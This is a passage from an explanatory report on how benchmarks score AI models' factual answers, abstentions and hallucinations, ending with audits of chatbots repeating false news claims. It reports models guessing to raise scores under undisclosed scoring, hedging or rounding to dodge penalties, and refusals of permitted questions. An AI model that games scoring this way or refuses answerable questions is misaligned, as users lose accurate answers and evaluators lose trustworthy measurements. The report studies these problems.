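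The highest possible cut-off, 50%, corresponds to an error penalty of 1, so F1 never penalizes a false answer more than it rewards a valid one. The penalty is smaller for weaker systems. If the best attainable F1 is 40%, the cut-off is 20%, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.25. To maximize F1, a worse system should therefore guess more, which is the opposite of what most users would want.

For F-beta, the same derivation gives a cut-off of F-beta ÷ (1 + β²). In the example, the F0.5 cut-off is 62%, so stating 1963 alone scores best, while the F2 cut-off is 18%, so stating all three dates scores best. The F0.5 cut-off can reach 80%, equivalent to a penalty of 4, but it falls when the system is weak. A developer who knows how harmful a falsehood is should therefore set the penalty directly to reflect that harm.

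(These results apply to counts pooled over many questions. Averaging a separate F1 for each question can give a different cut-off, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages.)

### Stating the penalty in the question

Most tests don't include instructions on how wrong answers are scored, so a model has to guess whether abstaining will raise or lower its score. Kalai and colleagues call this kind of undisclosed scoring a *closed rubric*. An *open rubric* includes the scoring rules in the question.

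"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. On WildBench's ten-point scale, such a reply may get only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

A closed rubric can greatly distort a comparison between models. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each error is penalized by more than about 0.08 points. When told in the prompt that errors had no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more, since GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly.

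The main experiment asked whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method is a consistency check.

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they are consistent, the system gives the first one. Otherwise it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues ran the check on four models in February 2026. The table shows points per 100 questions, without the check and then with it.

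| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's score in the first column, which is ordinary accuracy. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and 7 right ones. That's worthwhile for almost any use, but it lowers accuracy by 7 points, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the check raised every model's score, and it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

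This reversal has two different causes. At a penalty of 1, the cause is the penalty itself, and the model doesn't have to be told about it, since the third column shows that the check already wins when the model doesn't know. At a penalty of zero, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so the researchers changed the method and had it choose the better of its two answers instead. A system that always answers can't lose accuracy by abstaining, so the gain in the second column is weak evidence about the original check.

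Stating the penalty helped even without the check, raising scores by 3 to 20 points at a penalty of 1. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this gain was about as large as the gain from adding the check without stating the penalty. The result is more encouraging than that of Wang and colleagues, whose models barely changed their behaviour when the penalty rose. One difference is that Kalai and colleagues described the scoring as credit for abstaining, so the number in the prompt was also the confidence threshold. But describing it as a penalty gave similar results in a small additional test, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

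Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a closed rubric is closer to normal use. With a suitable penalty for each question, a closed rubric could also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which an open rubric reveals. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstained don't cover replies such as "I would guess", and they would like tests that do. They call the experiment stylized and don't treat it as a controlled comparison of the four models, which they ran on default settings without equalizing cost.

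### AA-Omniscience

The best-known current score that penalizes errors is the AA-Omniscience index, introduced for Artificial Analysis in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models get short factual questions from business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, but no documents or search tools, so the test measures memory and doesn't directly measure how they handle conflicting sources. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numerical confidence threshold.

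A grading model puts each reply into one of four groups: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The index is

100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a),

which is the points score at a penalty of 1. It runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is i ÷ (p + i + a).

In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a system that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but say that no model came close to abstaining on everything, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, at 39%, but its index was about −10 because its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

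Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though the test has become harder. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that most models could answer. Later that month, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Google's model first on the benchmark. The table uses figures from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis) for that model and for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy at the time. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures using the formulas above.

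| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Index (penalty of 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Points at a penalty of 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

These real models differ in the same way as systems A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, and it would score higher if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher at any larger penalty. The last row is a little unfair to Claude, because a model told about a penalty of 3 might have abstained more often.

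Claude Opus 5.5 came between them with an index of 48. Its two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is weak evidence of a real difference. Artificial Analysis asks each of the 3,000 questions once, and chance in the selection of questions alone gives Claude Fable 5.1's index a standard error of about 1.5 points. Memorized answers are probably not a serious problem. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on the published and private questions.

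Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so it can be high even when most of the model's answers are correct. If Astra got 70% of the questions right, for example, it would answer 0.59 × 30%, or about 18%, of all questions wrongly.

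It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's models are becoming more or less cautious. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The later 59% comes from the new version of the test, and the new and revised questions could have changed the rate. Dropping questions that a model got right can't change it, since right answers don't enter the calculation.

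In the same report, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about software code because it more often left key facts out of its responses. AA-Omniscience can't detect this kind of omission because each of its questions has one short answer.

### When a right answer lowers the score

Artificial Analysis (2026) also uses AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models, but there it weights accuracy at 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) at 5%. System A would get 10 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.25 = 7.25 points out of 15, and system B would get 10 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.82 = 8.6.

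Suppose system A learns the answers to five of the ten questions on which it abstained. It now has 65 right answers, the same 30 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. Its accuracy rises to 65%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 30 ÷ 40 = 75% to 30 ÷ 35 = 86%. Its total becomes 6.5 + 0.71 = 7.21, slightly less than before, even though the system is more useful and has made no new errors.

This happens because a right answer removes a question from the hallucination rate's denominator without changing the number of wrong answers in the numerator, which raises the rate. The effect is strongest in models that know a lot and rarely abstain. Based on its approximate figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is near the point where the problem starts. The AA-Omniscience index doesn't have this flaw, because each right answer adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, regardless of what the model does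 on other questions.

### Tests with questions that have no answer

In the tests described so far, every question has an answer, and a system abstains because it doesn't know that answer. Other tests include questions that nobody could answer as they stand. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, combines 20 such datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training a model to reason made it 24% worse at abstaining on average, even on maths and science questions.

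Those models are now old, and more recent results on the same benchmark suggest that much of the score depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues found that mentioning the option to abstain raised a small model's rate of correct abstention more than twice as much as training it to abstain did. Two AbstentionBench scores are therefore comparable only if both prompts mentioned abstaining or neither did.

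The proportion of unanswerable questions matters just as much. Suppose a system abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and wrongly abstains on 10% of answerable ones. Both rows of this table describe that same system.

| Unanswerable questions, out of 100 | Right abstentions | Wrong abstentions | Share of abstentions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |

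A developer who reads "89% of abstentions were right" and then deploys the system where only 5% of questions are unanswerable will find that most of its abstentions are mistakes. The two underlying rates, 80% and 10%, are more useful than any combined figure, because the developer can apply them to whatever mix of questions the users ask. (Even these rates will change if the users' questions are easier or harder than those in the test.)

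One remedy is to pair each unanswerable question with a version that differs only in the detail that makes it answerable, like the payphone problem that Li and Gu used with and without the initial rate. A system can't do well on such a test by learning that unanswerable questions tend to be longer or come from a particular subject.

Scoring by pair is stricter still, because the system gets credit only if it abstains on the unanswerable question and answers its twin correctly. Always abstaining and always answering both score zero. If a system abstains correctly on 80% of the unanswerable questions and gets 85% of the twins right, it will succeed on between 65% and 80% of the pairs. A result near 65% means its failures on the two kinds of question mostly fall in different pairs.

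For conflicting sources, a pair of test items could use the same question with different documents. In one version, two equally reliable pages give different dates, and a good system would report the disagreement. In the other, one of the pages carries a correction, and a good system would give the corrected date. A system that always omits disputed dates would fail this test, as would one that always picks a date.

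Half of the questions in a paired test are unanswerable, far more than in ordinary use, so the overall score still needs reweighting before it can be used to predict performance. Someone deliberately removed a detail to make these questions unanswerable, so the gap may also be easier to notice than the gaps in real questions.

### Risk–coverage curves

A system with an adjustable threshold has a coverage and a selective risk at each setting, and plotting these pairs produces a *risk–coverage curve*. A model that abstains without an adjustable threshold provides only one point on such a curve.

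To compare systems, researchers often reduce each curve to the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A smaller area is supposed to be better. System C is the invented example from the section on choosing a threshold, whose ten answers, ranked by confidence, had errors in fourth, eighth and tenth place. System D also answers ten questions, and its only error is the answer with the highest confidence.

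| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at 30% coverage | 0% | 33% |
| Risk at 70% coverage | 14% | 14% |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 30% | 10% |
| Area under the curve | 0.153 | 0.293 |
| Best score at a penalty of 3 | 3 points | 6 points |
| Best score at a penalty of 9 | 3 points | 0 points |

By area, system C is almost twice as good. But at a penalty of 3 points per error, system D earns twice as many points, because it can answer all ten questions with one error. System C earns more only when the penalty is more than 6. The area combines all these situations into one number, including levels of coverage that no developer would choose.

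The area also weights errors very unevenly. An error in the most confident answer affects the risk at every level of coverage, and it makes up all of the risk when the system answers only one question. With ten answers, that error adds 0.293 to the area, about 29 times as much as the 0.01 added by an error in the least confident answer. In a small test, a single unlucky error can therefore decide the ranking of systems.

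When many answers have the same confidence, the area also depends on the order in which the software happens to list them. If three out of ten answers are wrong and all ten have the same confidence, the area can range from 0.06 to 0.63.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different curve, which plots wrong answers as a share of all questions instead of answered ones. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' guarantee limits this same quantity. With this curve, an error ranked first counts only ten times as much as one ranked last, and the areas under the curve for systems C and D are 0.11 and 0.10. These areas are a fairer summary of two systems that each score better at some penalties, but each is still an average over every threshold. A developer who knows roughly how bad an error is can learn more from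 the scores at two or three penalties.

### Judges that misread abstentions

In most large tests, another language model judges whether each reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Its mistakes don't affect all systems equally. Suppose the judge marks some abstentions as wrong answers, perhaps because the reply discusses the question at length before declining. System B has 45 abstentions and system A has only 10, so at a penalty of 1, B's five-point lead disappears once the judge misreads one abstention in seven.

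Language models used as judges also err in the other direction. Kalai and colleagues note that they sometimes mark long, incorrect responses as correct, even in maths, which rewards a system for writing at length when it doesn't have the answer.

Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human markers and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge because it agreed best with the markers. That is good practice, but if abstentions are rare in the sample, a judge can have high overall agreement and still mark them wrongly. For a test of caution, it would be better to check a separate sample of replies the judge counted as abstentions, and another of long replies it counted as wrong.

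### Hedged and partial answers

Even a careful human can't fit some replies into the categories. In AA-Omniscience, "not attempted" applies only when the model gives no answer, so "I'm not certain, but probably 28.0" counts as an answer and, if wrong, is penalized as much as a flat assertion. The scoring gives no credit for telling the reader that the answer is uncertain, although the warning could prevent harm.

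Scoring is more lenient for partial answers. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8. The reply "25" counts as partially correct and neither gains nor loses points, so an unsure model can protect its score by rounding. This isn't necessarily bad, since readers in the study by Do and Geyer did well with text in which vaguer wording had replaced false details. But "I don't know" also scores zero, even though "25" is much more useful for most purposes.

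Partial answers also lower the hallucination rate, because they count as questions the model didn't get right but not as errors. A model that turned half its wrong answers into vague ones would halve its hallucination rate without abstaining more often.

Like the three-way reward used in training, these categories do not cover a reply that sets out both sides of a dispute, so a judge may well mark it either right or wrong. The simplest solution is to decide in advance how to score such a reply and tell both the judge and the system.

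### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong, a system that gives the correct answer loses points, and it loses more when the penalty for wrong answers is higher. Suppose a system gets 80 out of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 15. If the key is wrong for four of the 80, the system is scored as having 76 right and 9 wrong.

| | Correct key | Four errors in the key |
|---|---|---|
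| Right, wrong, abstained | 80, 5, 15 | 76, 9, 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 37.5% |
| Points at a penalty of 1 | 75 | 67 |
| Points at a penalty of 9 | 35 | −5 |

Four errors in the answer key lower accuracy by only four points, but they raise the hallucination rate by half. At a penalty of 9, they make a useful system look worse than one that never answers. If a share e of the key's answers is wrong and the penalty is L, a system that answers every question correctly scores at most 1 − e(1 + L) per question, or 0.6 points when e = 0.04 and L = 9. Scoring with a high penalty therefore requires a key with far fewer errors than measuring accuracy does.

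Making a test harder by selecting questions that models miss tends to raise the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. When every model misses a question, the question may be difficult or its official answer may be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer. If a filter keeps those 20 and only a fifth of the other 980, their share rises from 2% to 9%. Jackson and colleagues used models' results to make sure their questions were hard enough. They also filtered out ambiguous questions, and Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or erroneous ones for version 1.1, which should have removed some of these errors.

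When a question has several valid answers, the key can also be correct but incomplete. If the key for the Michael Jordan question lists only 1963, a system that also gives the professor's birth year is marked wrong on that answer and its precision falls from 100% to 50%, while a system that leaves the professor out gets a perfect score.

A developer who tunes a threshold on a test with an incomplete answer key will make the system too cautious. If the key is missing 20% of the valid answers, an answer that is valid with probability p is marked right with a probability of only 0.8p. At a penalty of 3, a candidate should need a 75% probability of being valid, but to earn points on this test it needs 0.75 ÷ 0.8 = 94%. The missing answers are also unlikely to be random. People who write a key tend to find the well-documented answers first, so a system tuned on it will learn to drop minority answers,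 which are already the easiest to lose.

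## What audits of public chatbots show

In 2024, popular chatbots often declined to answer questions about the news, but a year later they almost always answered. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, audited them throughout this period, so its figures give some idea of what users gained and lost as the chatbots became less cautious.

For each audit, NewsGuard chooses ten false claims that are spreading online. Its analysts present each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. They judge the responses themselves, which avoids the errors of model judges. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* defines three categories.

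- A *debunk* correctly refutes the claim.
- A *non-response* fails to refute it and instead says something like "I cannot provide an answer to this question."
- *Misinformation* repeats the claim, with or without a caveat urging caution.

### August 2024 and August 2025

The 2024 figures below come from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Both audits covered ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

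| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rebuttal | 51% | 65% | +14 |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% | −31 |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% | +17 |

NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". In its view, the chatbots stopped declining questions once they could search the web, and then treated unreliable pages as credible.

NewsGuard's headline was about the rise in repeated falsehoods, but correct rebuttals rose almost as much. If a rebuttal earns 1 point, a non-response earns 0 and a repeated falsehood loses L points, as in the cost rule, the chatbots scored 51 − 18L per 100 responses in 2024 and 65 − 35L in 2025. The 2024 score is higher when L is above about 0.8. Most people would probably say that repeating a false news story does at least as much harm as refuting one does good. If so, the more cautious chatbots of 2024 did better.

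### Why this is not a controlled comparison

The claims, the models and the chatbots' web access all changed between the two audits, so the figures can't isolate the effect of ending refusals. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had added web access and made the chatbots answer more prompts, and each change also made them more accurate on some prompts.

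The choice of claims may matter most. An audit of ten chatbots produces 300 responses, but they concern only ten claims, so a few difficult claims can change the result greatly. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), from one month before the August audit, reports 20% false claims, 5% non-responses and 75% rebuttals. Between July and August, false claims rose by 15 points while non-responses fell by only 5, so fewer refusals cannot explain at least 10 points of the rise. NewsGuard suggested that July's result was good because there was less breaking news.

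The break-even penalty depends heavily on which months are compared. The table adds the first monthly audit, in which NewsGuard found 30% false claims, 29% non-responses and 41% rebuttals.

| Audits compared | False claims | Rebuttals | Earlier chatbots score higher if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 and August 2025 | 18% → 35% | 51% → 65% | 0.8 |
| August 2024 and July 2025 | 18% → 20% | 51% → 75% | 12 |
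| July 2024 and August 2025 | 30% → 35% | 41% → 65% | about 5 |
| July 2024 and July 2025 | 30% → 20% | 41% → 75% | never |

In a July-to-July comparison, the later chatbots refused less, repeated fewer falsehoods and refuted more of them. The 0.8 figure is calculated correctly, but it is therefore poor evidence that caution was better.

Chatbots can also answer more questions without repeating more falsehoods. In NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), non-responses fell to 20% from 31% the month before, while false claims stayed at 18% and rebuttals rose to 62%.

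Results for individual chatbots, reported by The Decoder, also suggest that the drop in refusals explains only part of the rise in repeated false claims. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini 17%, compared with 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's Pi. None of them declined to answer, so Claude and Gemini avoided most of the falsehoods without refusing. Perplexity had refuted every claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to give up, yet it accounts for almost 5 of the 17 points by which the average rate rose.

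NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots. That is lower than in August 2025, but the claims tested were again different. The public summary doesn't give the share of non-responses, so the lower rate could reflect better answers, more refusals or easier claims. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots on ten claims in May, but the public summary, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), doesn't include a rate.

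### A third of responses, or 5%

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*). A few weeks later, researchers tested four chatbots on similar claims, and only 5% of responses supported them (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, October 2025).

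| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Claims | Spread by the Pravda network | 5 from NewsGuard's report, 3 widely debunked, 5 very specific ones from Pravda stories |
| Prompts | Neutral, leading and malicious, under its usual method | A yes/no question, with a request for an explanation and sources |
| False claim repeated with a caveat | Counts as misinformation | Counts only if the chatbot confirms the claim |
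| Responses counted as false | About 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |

The choice of claims explains at most part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues asked each question 32 times across the four chatbots, so the five questions from NewsGuard's report produced 160 responses. Even if all 21 false responses came from those five questions, the rate would be only 13%.

Differences in how responses were coded probably explain another part. Of the 34 responses that cited a Pravda site, 10 rejected the false claim but presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and another 10 called the claim unverified. NewsGuard might have counted some of these as misinformation. Counting all 20 would raise the rate from 5% to about 10%, although similar responses may have cited other sites.

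The prompts could account for the rest. If neutral questions produce false answers 5% of the time, the leading and malicious prompts would have to produce them 47% of the time to give an overall rate of 33%. That rate is plausible. In an earlier audit, *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), eight of ten chatbots wrote a local news item about a fictitious whistleblower when asked to.

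NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts because some real users have an agenda and some want to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to test these prompts, but not to average their results with those from neutral questions. A false answer may mislead someone who asks whether a story is true, but someone who requests a fake article isn't misled by getting one. NewsGuard also points out that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, so more fact-checks will be available to anyone who repeats an audit later.

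For a person asking a plain question, 5% is the better estimate of the false response rate, but the rate varies a lot by chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 false responses, and 13.5% of its responses were false. The other three chatbots averaged about 2%.

### Data voids

A *data void* is a topic with little or no reliable information online. Reputable outlets may never have covered an obscure false story, so a search for it returns mainly the pages that spread it. A chatbot asked about the story then answers from those pages.

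Alyukov and colleagues contrast this account with the theory that Russia is "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to absorb. They argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite Pravda sites in response to many kinds of question. The chatbots cited these sites in 34 of the 320 responses about narrower claims, but in none of the 96 about widely debunked claims.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 34 citations came from only five of the 13 questions, and 28 of them came from Microsoft's Copilot. All five questions were among the ten narrow ones, which would happen about 20% of the time even if the type of question made no difference. The test also measured which sites the chatbots cited, and in most of the responses that cited a Pravda site, the chatbot rejected the site's claim.

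Other evidence suggests that chatbots do worse when reliable sources are scarce. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that chatbots had been wrong about a fake Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned political video but gave correct answers after it published its fact checks. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, so their work may not explain the whole gap.

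The two sides of the grooming dispute disagree more about how often someone exploits the mechanism on purpose than about the mechanism itself. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) describes how Russian state media invented a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen and reported that he had been killed in Ukraine. Almost nothing else online mentioned the name, and several chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target topics with so little coverage, but they think the Pravda network copies content too indiscriminately to be doing so.

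For a chatbot designer, the intention matters less than what the search returns. In a data void, the retrieved pages may all agree on the falsehood, in which case methods that look for disagreement don't help. Declining to answer is reasonable here, especially in the first days of a news story, because the user can ask again when better sources exist.

Some falsehoods also spread through reputable outlets. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a claim from the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 that flight data showed a Chinese military cargo plane entering Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au both spread it. The tracking website and the airline denied it, yet six of 11 chatbots repeated it. A rule to trust only established news sites would not have prevented this.

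### Chatbots compared with search engines

None of these audits shows whether people would have done better without the chatbot. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR published a test that comes closer, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, and the two organisations wrote a neutral question and a leading one for each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from four search engines, along with any AI summaries at the top.

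NPR then asked three things about each AI response.

1. Does it begin with a correct yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
2. Does it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
3. Does it reach the right conclusion?

A response counted as a debunk if all three answers were yes, a complete failure if all three were no, and *muddled* otherwise. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically.

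The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three quarters of their 180 responses. According to Abu-Fadel, they failed to challenge a narrative in 12 responses (7%), while search results failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). That leaves roughly 33 muddled responses, or 18%. NPR treated muddled responses as a kind of failure but left them out of the comparison with search. If they are counted as failures, the chatbots failed about a quarter of the time, close to the 28% in NewsGuard's January audit.

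One muddled answer shows why the category is useful. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunk, which seems right, since many readers would stop before the warning. But those who read on would learn that Meta AI hadn't found official confirmation, which they wouldn't have learned if it had simply repeated the claim.

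The standard for search results was lenient too. A page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, even if every other link did. On the other hand, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. If 12 of the 18 failures came from Yandex, the other three engines would have failed on 6 of 90 pages, the same rate as the chatbots. The chatbots' advantage is encouraging, but the test covered only 15 narratives, so the result could easily change in another test.

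AI summaries debunked most of the narratives but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk the narrative. Bing's lower coverage came with lower accuracy, so its summaries were not limited to the questions it could answer well.

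Google disputed the method, arguing that many of the "failed" responses provided useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection is reasonable for muddled responses, but not for a summary that never challenges a false story. The second applies to every audit described here, because they measure what happens when someone asks about a known falsehood, not how often people do so. But rare questions are also the most likely to fall into a data void, so they are a sensible place to look for failures.

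### Whether a refusal is a failure

The audits treat refusals differently, and the choice can reverse a result.

| Audit | A refusal counts as |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | "No Misinformation", together with debunks |
| NewsGuard, monthly audits | A non-response, included in the "fail rate" |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Not supporting the falsehood |
| NPR | A complete failure, if it says nothing else |

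In the June 2024 audit, Sadeghi reported that 389 of 570 responses (68%) contained no misinformation. But 144 of those were refusals, and the other 245 (43% of all responses) refuted the claim. NewsGuard's monthly audits, which began in July, count a refusal as a failure. By that standard, the chatbots' failure rate in June was 57%, instead of the 32% NewsGuard reported.

The yearly comparison also changes direction depending on how refusals are counted. The chatbots' success rate fell from 82% in August 2024 to 65% in August 2025 if refusals count as successes, but rose from 51% to 65% if they count as failures. NewsGuard (2025) announced the results under a subheading with the words "average fail rate doubles", but only the rate of false claims had nearly doubled. According to the text below it, the broader fail rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49% to 35%.

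A fixed rule can't suit all three kinds of prompt. When someone asks a chatbot to write a fake news story, it should decline, but under NewsGuard's definitions a plain refusal adds to the fail rate. If 10 of the 31 percentage points of non-responses in August 2024 were refusals of this kind, and each was worth as much as a rebuttal, the break-even penalty would fall from 0.8 to about 0.2. Separate results for each kind of prompt would show how many non-responses were refusals of this kind.

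NewsGuard has a commercial interest in how people interpret these figures. It sells testing services to AI companies and licenses them its database of false claims, and it calls a chatbot that avoids such questions "an incomplete product". A chatbot needs fact-checks to refute a claim but not to decline a question, so NewsGuard benefits if developers see refusals as failures. Microsoft licenses NewsGuard's data for Copilot, one of the audited chatbots. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and NewsGuard has often published the separate rates readers need to recalculate them. NPR judged the responses itself, but it used NewsGuard's claims and fact-checks.

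### What the user would otherwise have read

The value of a refusal depends on what the user reads next. Suppose that everyone who got a non-response in August 2024 turned to a search engine, and that 85% found the truth there while 15% believed the falsehood. (These shares are based on NPR's 2026 search results and the generous assumption that readers pick the accurate link when there is one.) Of the 31 non-responses per 100, about 26 would lead to a correct belief and 5 to a false one. In total, 77 users per 100 would believe the truth, compared with 65 in August 2025. The 2024 chatbots would then be better whatever the penalty for error.

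They would be better if more than 45% of the users who got no answer found the truth elsewhere, since 51 + 0.45 × 31 is about 65. That share could well be lower if the users went back to the social media feed where they first saw the story.

The 85% is also probably too high for the questions that a chatbot ought to decline. Chatbots find their sources by searching, so they are likely to fail on many of the same questions as search engines. If a chatbot declined only where the sources were bad, users who searched instead would find the same ones. The chatbots and search engines got the same 30 questions, so NPR's data could test this by showing how often search results failed on the questions that the chatbots got wrong.

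Users who ask about a false story have often already seen it, and those who ask a leading question may already believe it. A refusal leaves any false belief in place, and a rebuttal helps these users more than it would help someone who had never heard the story. Refusing therefore does more harm here than on a question like Michael Jordan's birth year, where a user who gets no answer usually just remains unsure.

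Microsoft seems to have responded to NPR's test by withholding AI summaries. Bing no longer shows one for the questions that NPR reported as failures, so users now see only the links. This helps them only if at least one of those links challenges the false story.
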